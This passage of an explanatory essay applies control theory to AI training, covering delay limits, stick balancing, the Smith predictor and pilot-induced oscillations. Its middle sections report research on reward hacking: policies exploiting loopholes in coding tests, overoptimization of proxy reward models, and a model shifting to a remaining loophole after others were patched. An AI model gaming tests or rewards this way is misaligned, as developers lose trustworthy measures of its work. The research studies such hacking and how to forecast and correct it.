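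An upper bound rules out longer delays, but engineers need a lower bound to know that some controller will work. The exact maximum lies between the two and is still unknown for most plants. Ringh and colleagues calculated a lower bound by replacing a step that earlier researchers had approximated, and then adding an adjustable shift. For plants with one unstable pole $p$ and a larger zero $z$, their lower bound can approach the upper bound, which determines the maximum. For plants with two unstable poles, the shift improved the earlier lower bound by less than 3%, and a wide gap remained. Middleton and Miller had conjectured that their upper bound is too high in that case, because it depends only on the faster of the two growth rates.

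Controllers that change their rule over time can escape the limit. Middleton and Miller cite earlier work showing that a linear controller whose settings vary periodically can achieve any delay margin. Ringh and colleagues add that, without the restriction to linear time-invariant control, designers can achieve an arbitrarily large gain margin at the same time.

These results guarantee that the error eventually dies out, but they give little information about how large it becomes first. No controller can affect an error until its correction arrives, and in that time the error grows by a factor of $e^{pT}$, which is about 2.7 at $pT=1$, 7.4 at $pT=2$ and 148 at $pT=5$. A real plant may well fail before the correction arrives.

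### People who balance unstable things

People have reaction times, so they face the same limits. Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, had people stabilize an element whose growth rate kept rising until they lost control. The growth rate at which they lost control depended mainly on their effective delay and was roughly the inverse of that delay, which is the proportional limit, $pT=1$.

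Stick balancing is a harder task, because the hand controls the stick's acceleration and not its speed. A correction proportional to the angle alone can't keep a stick up if there is any delay, so the balancer must also respond to how fast the angle is changing. For a uniform stick of length $L$, the growth rate is $p=\sqrt{3g/(2L)}$, where $g$ is gravitational acceleration. Short sticks fall faster. With a reaction delay $\tau$, the shortest stick that proportional-derivative control can balance is

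$$L_{\text{crit}}=\frac{3}{4}\,g\,\tau^2,$$

which is the same as requiring $p\tau<\sqrt2$. Balogh gives a typical human reaction time of about 230 milliseconds and notes that people typically can't balance a stick shorter than 40 centimetres on a fingertip. The formula gives 39.

That agreement rests on two typical values. Kovacs, Milton and Insperger (2019), in *Virtual stick balancing*, tested the formula more thoroughly by changing the delay. They asked 27 novices to balance a simulated stick on a screen by moving a mouse. Every stick appeared 23 centimetres tall whatever its simulated length, so participants could judge the simulated length only by how the stick moved.

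To measure each participant's reaction delay, the experimenters hid the stick for half a second and timed the first strong correction after it reappeared. The average delay was 270 milliseconds. The computer added 122 milliseconds, and the experimenters then added up to 300 more in steps of 50. At each delay they searched for the shortest stick that the participant could keep within 20° of vertical for 20 seconds in at least one of five trials.

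The shortest stick length grew roughly with the square of the total delay. For 21 of the 27 participants, a curve of the form $L=a\tau^2$ explained more than 85% of the variation. All 27 fitted curves lay above the theoretical one, so the novices needed longer sticks than the theoretical minimum. At the average delays, that minimum is about 1.1 metres with no added delay and 3.5 metres with the full 300 milliseconds.

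Kovacs and colleagues attribute the difference to errors in perceiving the stick and in moving the hand. In one of their calculations, allowing for a 10% error in the response to the angle raises the shortest length from 0.7 to 1.7 metres. From the measured lengths, they estimate that the average participant's error was at most 14% if it concerned only the angle, or 40% if it concerned only the angular speed. These figures depend on the model being right, since the experiment didn't measure the errors separately. The test of the square law is also weaker than the fits suggest, because the total delay less than doubled. Participants also always went from short delays to long ones, so practice and fatigue could have affected the curve.

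Balogh's dissertation reports an experiment that varied the plant instead. Eighteen people balanced simulated sticks on six different days under six laws of motion, presented in varied orders. The laws ranged from one in which force sets speed to the ordinary one in which force sets acceleration. In each trial the stick shrank every second until it fell. Most of the shortest lengths that participants could balance lay between the theoretical limits for proportional and proportional-derivative control. Some participants did worse than the proportional limit, and none beat the proportional-derivative limit.

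Balogh found that a control law about halfway between the two fitted the group best, but it described six of the eighteen people poorly. The ceiling is the firmer result, because no one exceeded it, although a more sophisticated strategy could in principle have let them.

### An exploit that doubles

Suppose an exploit appears in a small share of a policy's outputs, and training doubles that share every $D$ hours. Then

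$$p=\frac{\ln 2}{D},\qquad\frac{1}{p}\approx1.44\,D.$$

Proportional correction can stop the exploit from growing only if the correction delay is shorter than about 1.44 doubling times. For any linear time-invariant controller that must work under an uncertain delay, the limit is about 2.89 doubling times.

If the share doubles every 48 hours, these limits are 69 and 139 hours. With a delay of 48 hours, proportional correction works only if, each hour, the people in charge remove between 1.4% and 2.4% of the share they observed 48 hours earlier. Removing less lets the exploit grow, and removing more makes the share swing up and down by increasing amounts.

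With a four-month delay, as in the goblin episode, proportional correction could stabilize only exploits that take longer than about 2.8 months to double.

The assumption of exponential growth can hold only early on. A share can't exceed 100%, so growth has to slow as the exploit saturates. In the simplest model, the share $s$ grows at the rate $p\,s(1-s)$. An exploit that starts at 0.1% and initially doubles every 48 hours takes about two weeks to reach 10%, and until then it grows almost exponentially. At 50%, its relative growth rate has halved.

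In the linear model, the error grows forever if the correction gain $K$ is below $p$. With saturation and a short enough delay, the share of outputs containing the exploit instead settles at $1-K/p$, so a gain of $0.8\,p$ leaves the exploit in 20% of outputs. The share also can't fall below zero, so overcorrection would have to show up as some other fault, such as a policy that avoids harmless behaviour resembling the exploit.

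The illustration fits gradual adjustments better than a patch that removes all reward for the exploit, because such a patch changes $p$ itself. If the patch makes $p$ negative, the exploit dies out without further correction, and the 1.44 limit no longer applies. The delay still determines how far the exploit spreads before the patch acts. During the early, exponential phase, a delay of four doubling times makes the exploit sixteen times as common.

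## Predicting the effect of corrections still under way: the Smith predictor

The bather in the shower could avoid overshooting by allowing for the hot water already in the pipe, instead of turning the tap more cautiously. In 1957 the engineer O. J. M. Smith turned this idea into a control scheme, now called the Smith predictor. It uses a model of the plant to calculate the effect of corrections still under way, so that the controller doesn't repeat them.

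The supply line consists of corrections that have been ordered but have not yet taken effect. Like the water in the shower pipe, it is part of the system's state. Mirkin therefore regards compensating for dead time as a natural extension of the classical methods for controlling a plant through its state.

### How the scheme works

The controller sends every correction to the plant and also to two copies of a model. One copy has no dead time, so it calculates the result that the plant should reach one dead time from now. The other copy includes the dead time and calculates what the measurement should show already. The scheme then repeats three steps:

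1. Subtract the delayed prediction from the measurement. The difference is whatever the model failed to predict, such as a disturbance.
2. Add this difference to the undelayed prediction.
3. Compare the sum with the target, and correct the error that remains.

In the simplest loop, where the plant only adds up corrections, these steps reduce to a subtraction. With $x$ for the measured error, $u$ for the rate of correction, $k$ for the gain and $T$ for the dead time,

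$$u(t)=k\left[x(t)-\int_{t-T}^{t}u(s)\,ds\right].$$

The integral is the supply line. In the earlier example, with an initial error of 10 units, a gain of 0.5 per day and a dead time of 4 days, the error swung to $-15$ by day 10. With the predictor, the controller again starts at 5 units per day but slows down as the supply line fills. On day 4 the measured error is still 10, but the controller has ordered 8.6 units and is adding less than 0.7 units per day. The error then falls to 3.7 on day 6 and 0.5 on day 10, and never crosses zero.

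### Why the delay drops out of the stability condition

A linear component multiplies a sine wave by a complex number, whose size is the factor by which the wave grows and whose angle is the shift in its phase. Let $C$ stand for the controller, $G$ for the plant without its dead time, and $D=e^{-i\omega T}$ for the dead time. With a target $r$ and a measured result $y$, ordinary feedback means that $u=C(r-y)$ and $y=GDu$, so

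$$y=\frac{CGD}{1+CGD}\,r.$$

If the denominator is zero at some frequency, a wave of that frequency keeps circulating without any input, and the loop is at the edge of stability. The denominator contains $D$, so the delay affects stability.

In the Smith predictor, with hats marking the model's versions of the plant and the delay, the correction is

$$u=C\left[r-\hat G u-\left(y-\hat G\hat D u\right)\right].$$

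Substituting $y=GDu$ gives

$$y=\frac{CGD}{1+C\hat G-C\hat G\hat D+CGD}\,r.$$

With an exact model the last two terms of the denominator cancel, which leaves

$$y=\frac{CG}{1+CG}\,D\,r.$$

The denominator no longer contains the delay, so if the plant is stable by itself, the designer can choose the gain as though there were no dead time. But $D$ still multiplies the whole response, so the output is the same as in a loop without dead time, but delayed by $T$.

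A disturbance $w$ in the measured result leads to

$$y=\left(1-\frac{CG}{1+CG}\,D\right)w.$$

The second term is the correction, and it too arrives $T$ late. Until then the disturbance has its full effect.

### A process with 94 seconds of dead time

MathWorks' *Control of Processes with Long Dead Time*, an example for its engineering software MATLAB, applies the Smith predictor to a process typical of the chemical industry. A correction has no effect for 93.9 seconds. The output then changes gradually, completing 63% of its total change in the next 40.2 seconds.

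The example begins with proportional-integral (PI) control, which responds to the current error and the accumulated past error. With a gain of 0.05, the loop takes about 600 seconds to settle. Higher gains speed it up but cause more overshoot, and the loop is unstable above about 0.14.

With the predictor, MathWorks raises the gain to 0.574, four times that limit. The result still doesn't move for 93.9 seconds after the target changes. It then approaches the new target without overshoot and comes within 2% of it about 143 seconds after the change.

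All this assumes that the model is exact. MathWorks also tried both controllers on two slightly different plants, one weaker and faster than the model, with a dead time of 90 seconds, and one stronger and slower, with a dead time of 100 seconds. Both controllers were sensitive to the change. To make the predictor less sensitive, MathWorks filtered the difference between the measurement and the delayed prediction more heavily, so that the controller reacted less to rapid variations in it. The three plants then responded more alike, but the response with the exact model became slightly slower.

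The filter can't remove the delay in correcting disturbances. An ideal filter would shift its input forward by 93.9 seconds, which would require future measurements. MathWorks tested an approximation that corrected disturbances faster, but this design used a gain of only 0.144 and responded more slowly to changes in the target.

### How wrong the model may be

Suppose the model of the simplest loop assumes a dead time of $\hat T$ when the real one is $T$. A wave can then circulate only if

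$$\sqrt{\omega^2+k^2}=k\left|e^{-i\omega T}-e^{-i\omega\hat T}\right|.$$

No frequency satisfies this equation when $T$ and $\hat T$ differ by less than about $1.48/k$, so the loop is then stable however long the dead time is. At a gain of 0.5 per day, the estimate can be wrong by almost 3 days, whereas without the predictor the dead time itself had to be below 3.14 days.

The predictor is useful because it permits higher gains, but higher gains leave less room for error in the estimated delay. At a gain of 5 per day, the estimate must be right to within about 7 hours. For MathWorks' fast controller without its filter, the same calculation allows an error of 18 seconds in a dead time of 94 seconds.

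The simplest loop tolerates more error in the strength of corrections. If every correction has $g$ times its predicted effect, the loop is stable at any dead time as long as $g$ is between 0 and 2.

With other plants, the Smith predictor can tolerate much less error in its model. Hajdu and Insperger (2013), in *Time Domain Analysis of the Smith Predictor in Case of Parameter Uncertainties*, calculated which gains stabilize a hanging pendulum that the controller pushes according to its angle and angular speed. When the model slightly overestimated how strongly gravity pulls the pendulum back, the range of workable gains shrank to a tiny region near zero. A slight underestimate made little difference, and errors in the delay mattered less than errors in the pendulum's own properties. The pendulum is an extreme case because it has no friction, so only the controller damps its swings.

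### Errors that drift or grow

The plant and the model receive the same corrections, so no correction can change the difference between them. The original predictor in effect assumes that this difference will stay constant for one dead time. If it changes during that time, the corrections fall short by the amount of the change.

A steady drift therefore leaves a permanent error in a plant that holds its position, like the shower. If something adds one unit of error per day and the dead time is 4 days, 4 units remain even if the controller removes all of the predicted error. Taşdelen and Özbay, in *On Smith Predictor-Based Controller Design for Systems with Integral Action*, attribute many later modifications of the Smith predictor to a proof that the original can't reject such disturbances.

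Taşdelen and Özbay's modified predictor controls a flexible robot arm with a dead time of 0.2 seconds. It eventually removes constant disturbances and periodic ones of a known frequency. It can tolerate 0.27 seconds of extra delay or a threefold rise in gain. In one simulation, it remained stable even though the real gain and delay were both 25% above the modelled values and the model ignored the arm's flexibility. An earlier modified predictor became unstable under the same conditions.

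If the plant is unstable, with growth rate $p$, the difference grows by a factor of $e^{pT}$ before a correction based on it arrives. The shortfall then also grows without limit, even if the model is perfect. Hajdu and Insperger found, however, that the original predictor can stabilize an inverted pendulum if its model is badly wrong, for example if it treats the pendulum as hanging. The prediction then contributes little, and the controller works much like ordinary delayed feedback, with the same limit on the delay.

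Finite spectrum assignment, a method developed after Smith's, avoids the problem by starting each prediction from the latest measurement and including the growth. For the unstable plant of the previous section, it predicts the error one dead time ahead as

$$\hat x(t+T)=e^{pT}x(t)-\int_{t-T}^{t}e^{p(t-s)}\,u(s)\,ds.$$

If the controller corrects this predicted error with a gain $K$ above $p$, the real error shrinks at the rate $K-p$ once the first correction has arrived. With an exact model, this works for any dead time. At $p=0$, the formula matches the Smith predictor's for the simplest loop.

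The factor $e^{pT}$ also multiplies any measurement error. Molnar and Insperger (2014) warn in *On the robust stabilizability of unstable systems with feedback delay* that a mismatched model or an inexact implementation can make this method unstable too.

### What a predictor for reward patches would need

Anyone applying this scheme to reward patches would need a record of patches in progress and a forecast of how the policy will respond to them. The record would list which training run includes each patch and when a model from that run will be in use. It should be written down, since people tend to neglect pending corrections.

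In the goblin episode, OpenAI knew that GPT-5.5 had started training before the fix, which was the essential information for a predictor. A predictor would have compared GPT-5.5's rate of goblin mentions with the rate expected from a model trained without the fix, and only a difference would have justified another patch.

Judged by the simplest loop, the forecast could be quite rough, as long as it got the direction of a patch's effect right and the real effect was less than twice the predicted one. An exploit that keeps spreading during the delay is harder to handle, because the forecast multiplies any error in the measured share. With a delay of four doubling times, a measured share of 1% gives a forecast of 16%, and 1.5% gives 24%.

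New exploits could also arrive steadily, like the drift in the shower. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites an August 2026 post by Anthropic on reward hacks and loopholes that began to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. A forecast that covers only known exploits would always miss those that appear during one correction delay.

### Over-optimization curves as a forecast

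The best-known forecast of what a policy does under a flawed reward comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's score under the gold model.

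They measured how far optimization had moved the policy by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. They tried best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and reinforcement learning. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, following

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\text{and}\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

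Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ how quickly over-optimization reduces it, with different values for the two methods. The best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning score peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at $e$ times that distance. Without a penalty on divergence, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the curve indicates roughly when the peak will come.

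Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results up to $n=1{,}000$, then tested its prediction by running the experiment up to $n=60{,}000$. The prediction held. Sixty times as many samples raise $d$ by only 30%, so this was a smaller extrapolation than it seems.

The formula also gives a forecast for one kind of correction, which is to collect fresh judgements and train a new reward model. If developers do this at equal distances, so that training has $k$ rounds, and if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, the final score is

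$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Under the formula, splitting training into two rounds raises the gain by 69% at the distance where a single round would peak. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expected the formula to fail when rounds become very short.

A predictor must also compare its forecast with measurements, and the curves are less helpful for this. Developers see the proxy score during training, but Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for it. The gold score corresponds to human judgement, which developers can only sample at some expense. Gao and colleagues also advised caution in extrapolating, because the curves may no longer hold once models can actively manipulate the proxy.

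### How well forecasts transfer

The shape of the curves transfers fairly well to other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to existing results from methods that train on preference data without a separate reward model. The typical error was half that of a quadratic curve, but the fit did not test whether the formula could predict results in advance.

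It is less clear how the coefficients transfer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model but less regularly with the amount of data. The size of the policy had little effect on over-optimization, but *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that the experiments covered only two policy sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled in the dependence on data. In their model, the gain from $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$ satisfies

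$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread in the quality of answers and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. To optimize further by one unit of divergence without outrunning the data, developers need about 2.7 times as many comparisons. So a patch that only adds more data of the same kind should help rather little.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The predicted growth, in proportion to $\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. Growth in proportion to $\log M$ fit almost as well, so the data are only weak evidence for the exact form. They have not yet tested the formula with human preferences or in an actual training run.

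Testing the reward model alone is a poor substitute for such a forecast. Wang and colleagues describe work on reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring. These models did better in validation, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained against them.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator that predicts when hacking will take over in coding tasks. For every training problem, it tracks the probabilities that the policy's answer is correct, a hack or something else. It draws simulated answers, calculates how the rewards for them would change the probabilities on all the problems, and repeats. They fitted it to 10 runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict runs of a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new training set-ups.

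The simulator's prediction of the step at which half the answers would be hacks was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each set-up. Training schedules picked with the simulator's help delayed the takeover by hacks by 97% on average compared with standard ones. But the training problems came from the same pool throughout, the loopholes were known, and nobody patched the reward during a run. The result also may not carry over to very different tasks, since *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws do not exist for arbitrary reinforcement learning environments.

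In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) measured how a policy responds when the reward changes. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on tests that contained three loopholes. After about 180 steps, when 40% of its answers were hacks, they copied the model and continued training the copies under different rewards.

Beigi and colleagues patched two of the three loopholes in three copies of the policy. Hacking increased, because training shifted the policy to the remaining loophole, and after 60 steps hacks through it made up 49% to 61% of the answers. Another copy trained on an accurate reward, and its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. When they brought back the flawed reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

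Policies with low hack rates can therefore respond very differently, depending on their earlier training. To detect the difference, Beigi and colleagues showed the model examples of hacks and asked whether each one solved the task, whether the tests would accept it and why. Throughout the training on the accurate reward, the model's answers to all three questions scored high for about 73% of the examples. In the original run, this share had passed 35% about 40 steps before hacking took hold. Among checkpoints with hack rates below 5%, the hack rate twenty steps later was 37% for those with a high share and 5% for those with a low share. After the patches, the model's ability to explain the remaining loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that loophole did, so this warning is useful only if developers can respond within that time.

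## Pilots who destabilize the aircraft they are correcting

A pilot who corrects an aircraft's pitch too strongly and too late can make its nose swing up and down, much as the bather makes the water alternate between hot and cold. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, adds that the aircraft's motion must be about 180° out of phase with the pilot's inputs, and that the swings must be large enough to disturb the task. The pilot then has to stop landing or refuelling to deal with the swings. A student who balloons up and down once or twice before touching down does not meet this definition.

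Klyde, McRuer and Myers (1995) argue in *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* that, despite the name, pilots' mistakes seldom cause severe pilot-induced oscillations. More often, the aircraft responds late or too strongly, and ordinary piloting then leads to oscillation.

### How pilots adapt to the aircraft

Like the stick balancers in the earlier experiments, pilots have a reaction time, but they also adjust their behaviour to the aircraft. If the control stick is twice as sensitive, they soon move it half as far. If the aircraft responds gradually, they react to the error's trend as well as its size.

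As a result, pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way whatever the aircraft. The crossover model, which the engineer Duane McRuer made standard, describes this combination. It multiplies a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, near the crossover frequency $\omega_c$, by

$$Y_pY_c\approx\frac{\omega_c\,e^{-i\omega\tau}}{i\omega},\qquad\omega_c=K_pK_c.$$

$Y_p$ and $Y_c$ stand for the pilot and the aircraft, and $K_p$ and $K_c$ are their gains. The effective delay $\tau$ combines the pilot's reaction time and muscle lag with the aircraft's shortest lags. Dividing by $i\omega$ represents integration and the exponential represents dead time, so adding feedback gives the shower equation with gain $\omega_c$.

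The National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997) puts the delay $\tau$ at about 0.3 seconds for an aircraft that pilots rate as excellent, with about 0.1 seconds coming from the aircraft. The loop is stable only while $\omega_c\tau$ is below $\pi/2$, so the crossover frequency $\omega_c$ must stay below 5.2 radians per second. In demanding tasks, pilots raise it to about two thirds of that limit, which leaves a gain margin of 1.5. The product $\omega_c\tau$ is then 1.05, well above the limit of 0.79 in the engineers' rules of thumb. The phase margin is 30° by the formula and about 25° by the Council's estimate, so an extra delay of 0.12 to 0.15 seconds would reduce it to zero.

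This works as long as the aircraft stays the same. Klyde and colleagues explain that after a sudden change in the aircraft, pilots at first keep the behaviour that suited it before. They can do so for anywhere from one or two reaction times to many seconds.

The model also applies only while the pilot is reacting to errors. Once a regular oscillation begins, pilots often move the stick in time with it, which they can do without lag at up to about three cycles per second. All the lag in the loop then comes from the aircraft.

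A flight experiment shows how much the aircraft's share matters by comparing two configurations that differed almost only in their lag at high frequencies. The National Research Council calculates that, for a pilot who moves the stick in proportion to the pitch error, the loop reaches the edge of stability at 6.17 radians per second with the first configuration and at 3.54 with the second. The first received ratings of 2, 2 and 3, and the second 8, 10 and 8, on a scale where 1 is best and 10 means uncontrollable. Several pilot-induced oscillations occurred with the second configuration.

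### Why larger commands arrive later

An actuator, the device that moves a control surface such as the elevator, has a maximum speed. If the pilot's commands stay within that speed, the surface follows with hardly any lag. If the pilot commands a larger movement in the same time, and it requires more than the maximum speed, the surface falls behind. When the pilot then reverses the stick, the surface keeps moving in the old direction until the commanded position comes back to meet it.

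This is rate limiting. A command that swings by $A$ to either side at frequency $\omega$ demands a top speed of $A\omega$. With $V$ for the actuator's maximum speed, Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, derive the additional phase lag as

$$\Delta\varphi=\arccos\left(\frac{\pi V}{2A\omega}\right).$$

The formula holds when the actuator moves at its maximum speed throughout the cycle, which requires $A\omega$ to be at least $1.86\,V$. At that threshold, the added lag is already 32°. There is no added lag when $A\omega$ is below $V$.

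The X-15, an American rocket plane, oscillated severely while landing from its first flight in June 1959. Its horizontal tail could move at most 15° per second, and the oscillation had a frequency of about 3.3 radians per second. At that frequency, the tail can follow a command of 3° to either side without added lag. A command of 9° adds about 37° of phase lag, equivalent to 0.2 seconds of dead time, and a command of 15° adds about 62°, or 0.33 seconds. A pilot who pushes harder against a growing swing therefore also delays the correction, whereas the delay in a linear loop doesn't depend on the size of the error.

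According to the National Research Council, when a pilot is already close to the actuator's rate limit, increasing the input by only 10% to 20% may eliminate the whole 25° phase margin. A rate limiter on its own adds that much lag only when the demanded speed is about 70% above the limit. The 10% to 20% figure is plausible only if the feedback loop raises the demanded speed further, which it can do because the swings grow as the margin shrinks, and larger swings push the actuator further past its limit.

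In *Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild (2021) calculated how actuator rate limiting affects the X-15 when the pilot responds in proportion to the pitch error. Without rate limiting, the loop is stable up to 7.1 times the baseline gain. With rate limiting, a sustained oscillation becomes possible at 2.4 times the baseline. Between these two gains, a small disturbance dies out, but a large enough one starts the oscillation, and the pilot must then reduce the gain below 2.4 times the baseline to stop it. A faster actuator doesn't change this threshold, but it does increase the size of the disturbance needed to start the oscillation.

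This explains the sudden onset that test pilots describe, in which an aircraft is easy to control moments before it becomes almost uncontrollable. It also shows how misleading the linear stability limit can be, since all gains between 2.4 and 7.1 look safe as long as disturbances are small.

### The YF-22, the Gripen and the Space Shuttle

On April 25, 1992, the pilot of a YF-22, a prototype of the American F-22 fighter, broke off a low approach at Edwards Air Force Base in California. As he raised the landing gear, the control system automatically changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. The nozzles that steer the aircraft by deflecting its exhaust were on, although test procedures required them to be off at low altitude. Together, these made the stick much more sensitive than the designers had intended for slow, low flight. The National Research Council's *Varieties of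 Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) identifies the unexpected change in sensitivity as the trigger for the instability that followed.

About 12 metres above the runway, the aircraft pitched up and down four or five times at 4.2 radians per second (one cycle every 1.5 seconds), then struck the ground. The pilot got out safely, but the aircraft was destroyed. He at first thought something had failed, but the investigators found no malfunction.

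The flight record closely fits the rate-limiting account. A tail that always moves at its maximum speed of 60° per second would swing 22° to either side at this frequency, and the recorded swing was about 20°. The nose lagged the tail by roughly 190° of phase, slightly more than half a cycle.

In 1993 a JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter, crashed during a display at the Stockholm Water Festival. The pilot had rolled quickly to level the wings, which drove the control surfaces to their maximum deflection and then to their maximum speed. The aircraft rolled more than he expected, so he reversed the stick, which required still more movement from the surfaces. The delay between moving the stick and a change in pitch acceleration grew from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. The nose rose steeply, and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds. Neither he nor anyone in the crowd was hurt.

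The National Research Council classes this accident as ultimately non-oscillatory because the pitch error diverged instead of swinging back and forth. The Gripen's airframe is unstable, and its computers stabilize it with the same control surfaces that the pilot uses. Once those surfaces were moving at their maximum rate, the automatic stabilization was ineffective too.

The US Air Force Test Pilot School examined this effect in 1997 with an aircraft that could imitate others. Three pilots flew it with the actuators limited to seven different speeds, from 10° to 157° per second. According to Klyde and Mitchell, one imitated aircraft was stable without automatic feedback, and no pilot reported an oscillation in it even at the lowest limit. Another was designed to respond identically but relied on automatic feedback to stabilize a very unstable airframe. Every reduction of its actuator speed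 led to at least one growing oscillation. The sample of pilots was small, but the difference between the two aircraft was large.

The Space Shuttle's oscillation occurred in 1977, on the last free flight of the test orbiter Enterprise. Klyde and colleagues trace it to an approach about 30 miles per hour too fast. The pilot used the speed brake and lowered the nose to reach the intended touchdown point, and these corrections upset the approach. Smith (1981), in *Analysis of a longitudinal pilot-induced oscillation experienced on the approach and landing*, reports pilot inputs of up to 20° from peak to peak, at a frequency of 3 to 3.5 radians per second. These inputs exceeded the rate limit for pitch commands. The orbiter landed, and NASA began changing its controls and landing procedures.

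Nguyen and colleagues modelled the orbiter with a delay of 0.4 seconds, the longest that NASA's analysis had considered. When the stick moved by 15° to either side at 1.55 radians per second, the aircraft's pitch rate could settle into a small swing that lagged the stick by 22° of phase or a much larger one that lagged it by 177°. A single disturbance moved the aircraft from the small swing to the large one. Reducing the stick movement did not change the size of the swing until the movement fell below 3.9°, when the aircraft jumped back to the small swing. The simulated frequency is about half the frequency in the flight, so this is better evidence for the mechanism than for what happened that day.

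### Three categories and the tests for them

The National Research Council sorts pilot-induced oscillations by how far the control loop departs from linear behaviour. In Category I, the loop is essentially linear, and the oscillation usually comes from too much lag or an aircraft that is too sensitive. In Category II, actuators also reach their maximum speed or deflection. In Category III, the aircraft or the pilot switches from one way of responding to another, as when the YF-22's landing gear went up. Klyde describes Category II as the most common severe kind and Category III as rare but always severe.

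Most criteria for predicting these oscillations apply only to Category I. The National Research Council's *Criteria for Assessing Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Potential* (1997) lists five prominent ones and singles out one pair of measures, bandwidth and phase delay, as popular and effective. For an aircraft with good handling, bandwidth is the frequency at which the pitch angle lags the stick by 135°, which would leave a purely proportional pilot a phase margin of 45°. Phase delay measures how quickly the lag increases at higher frequencies. In the flight experiment with two configurations, the good one had a bandwidth of 3.03 radians per second and a phase delay of 0.054 seconds, while the bad one had 2.14 radians per second and 0.19 seconds.

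A second criterion, the gain/phase template, compares the whole gain-phase curve with acceptable regions on a chart. The Neal–Smith and Smith–Geddes criteria add an explicit model of the pilot, and the dropback criterion measures how far the nose falls back when the pilot ends a pitch command. The Council judged that none of the five was enough by itself.

Klyde and Mitchell applied linear criteria to the X-15, and by those criteria it should not have been prone to oscillation. Engineers have since used the open-loop onset point to assess Category II oscillations. They find the lowest frequency at which rate limiting begins in the closed loop, and check where the gain and phase at that frequency lie relative to a danger zone. Nguyen and colleagues applied the usual procedure to the X-15 with its original actuator and got a point very close to the zone's boundary. Their own calculation found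 a second possible onset point inside the zone, which the usual procedure had missed.

Piloted tests can miss the problem too. Investigators could not reproduce the YF-22's oscillation in ground simulators. In another ground simulation, seven pilots flew the unstable aircraft from the Test Pilot School's experiment with a low rate limit. Six encountered growing oscillations and gave it the worst possible rating. The seventh flew it twice without difficulty, because he corrected more slowly than the others and never reached the limit. Klyde and Mitchell remark that if he had been a manufacturer's chief test pilot, the company might have built the aircraft.

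### Letting go of the stick, and other remedies

The simplest remedy is for the pilot to correct less or release the stick. This usually works for a mild, linear oscillation in an aircraft that is stable by itself. It helps much less when the aircraft is unstable or an obstacle is close. In the Shuttle simulation, easing off gradually had almost no effect, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that only releasing the stick would have worked, which a pilot just above a runway can hardly do.

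Designers can instead lower the gain automatically. NASA gave the Shuttle a filter that made the stick less sensitive when the size and frequency of the pilot's inputs suggested an oscillation. Powers writes in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities* that NASA also changed its procedures to make the landing easier. Klyde and Mitchell found no reports of later Shuttle pitch oscillations in the open literature. NASA made both changes together, so we can't tell from this record how much the filter contributed.

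Phase compensation reduces the added lag directly. A US Navy system reverses the actuator as soon as it is moving at maximum speed in the opposite direction to the command, without waiting for it to reach the commanded position. An early version was sensitive to noise and tended to drift away from that position. Saab's system for the Gripen reverses the actuator similarly quickly using a feedback filter, which adds some delay, and went into production after flight tests. The German aerospace centre DLR's system shrinks the command so that the actuator can follow it on time. None of these systems makes the actuator faster, so the pilot gets a quicker response but not the full movement demanded. Klyde and Mitchell think such filters reduce a deficiency in the aircraft without removing it.

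A pilot may not know that the actuator has reached its limit, since most modern aircraft have no mechanical link between the stick and the control surface. Klyde therefore developed a system for Category II that pushes back on the stick when the surface falls too far behind, while lowering the gain of the command. In flight tests with pilots from NASA and industry, the system significantly reduced losses of control. Klyde leaves abrupt changes of control mode as an open problem and expects them to matter for new electric aircraft that change mode several times between hovering and cruising.

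### Urgency raises the gain

Pilots tend to correct harder when more is at stake, which works against all these remedies. In the crossover model, a more urgent task raises the pilot's gain and with it the crossover frequency. This makes control more precise but reduces the delay margin. The National Research Council lists stress, the threat of a collision and intense concentration on a single cue among the factors that can raise the gain too much.

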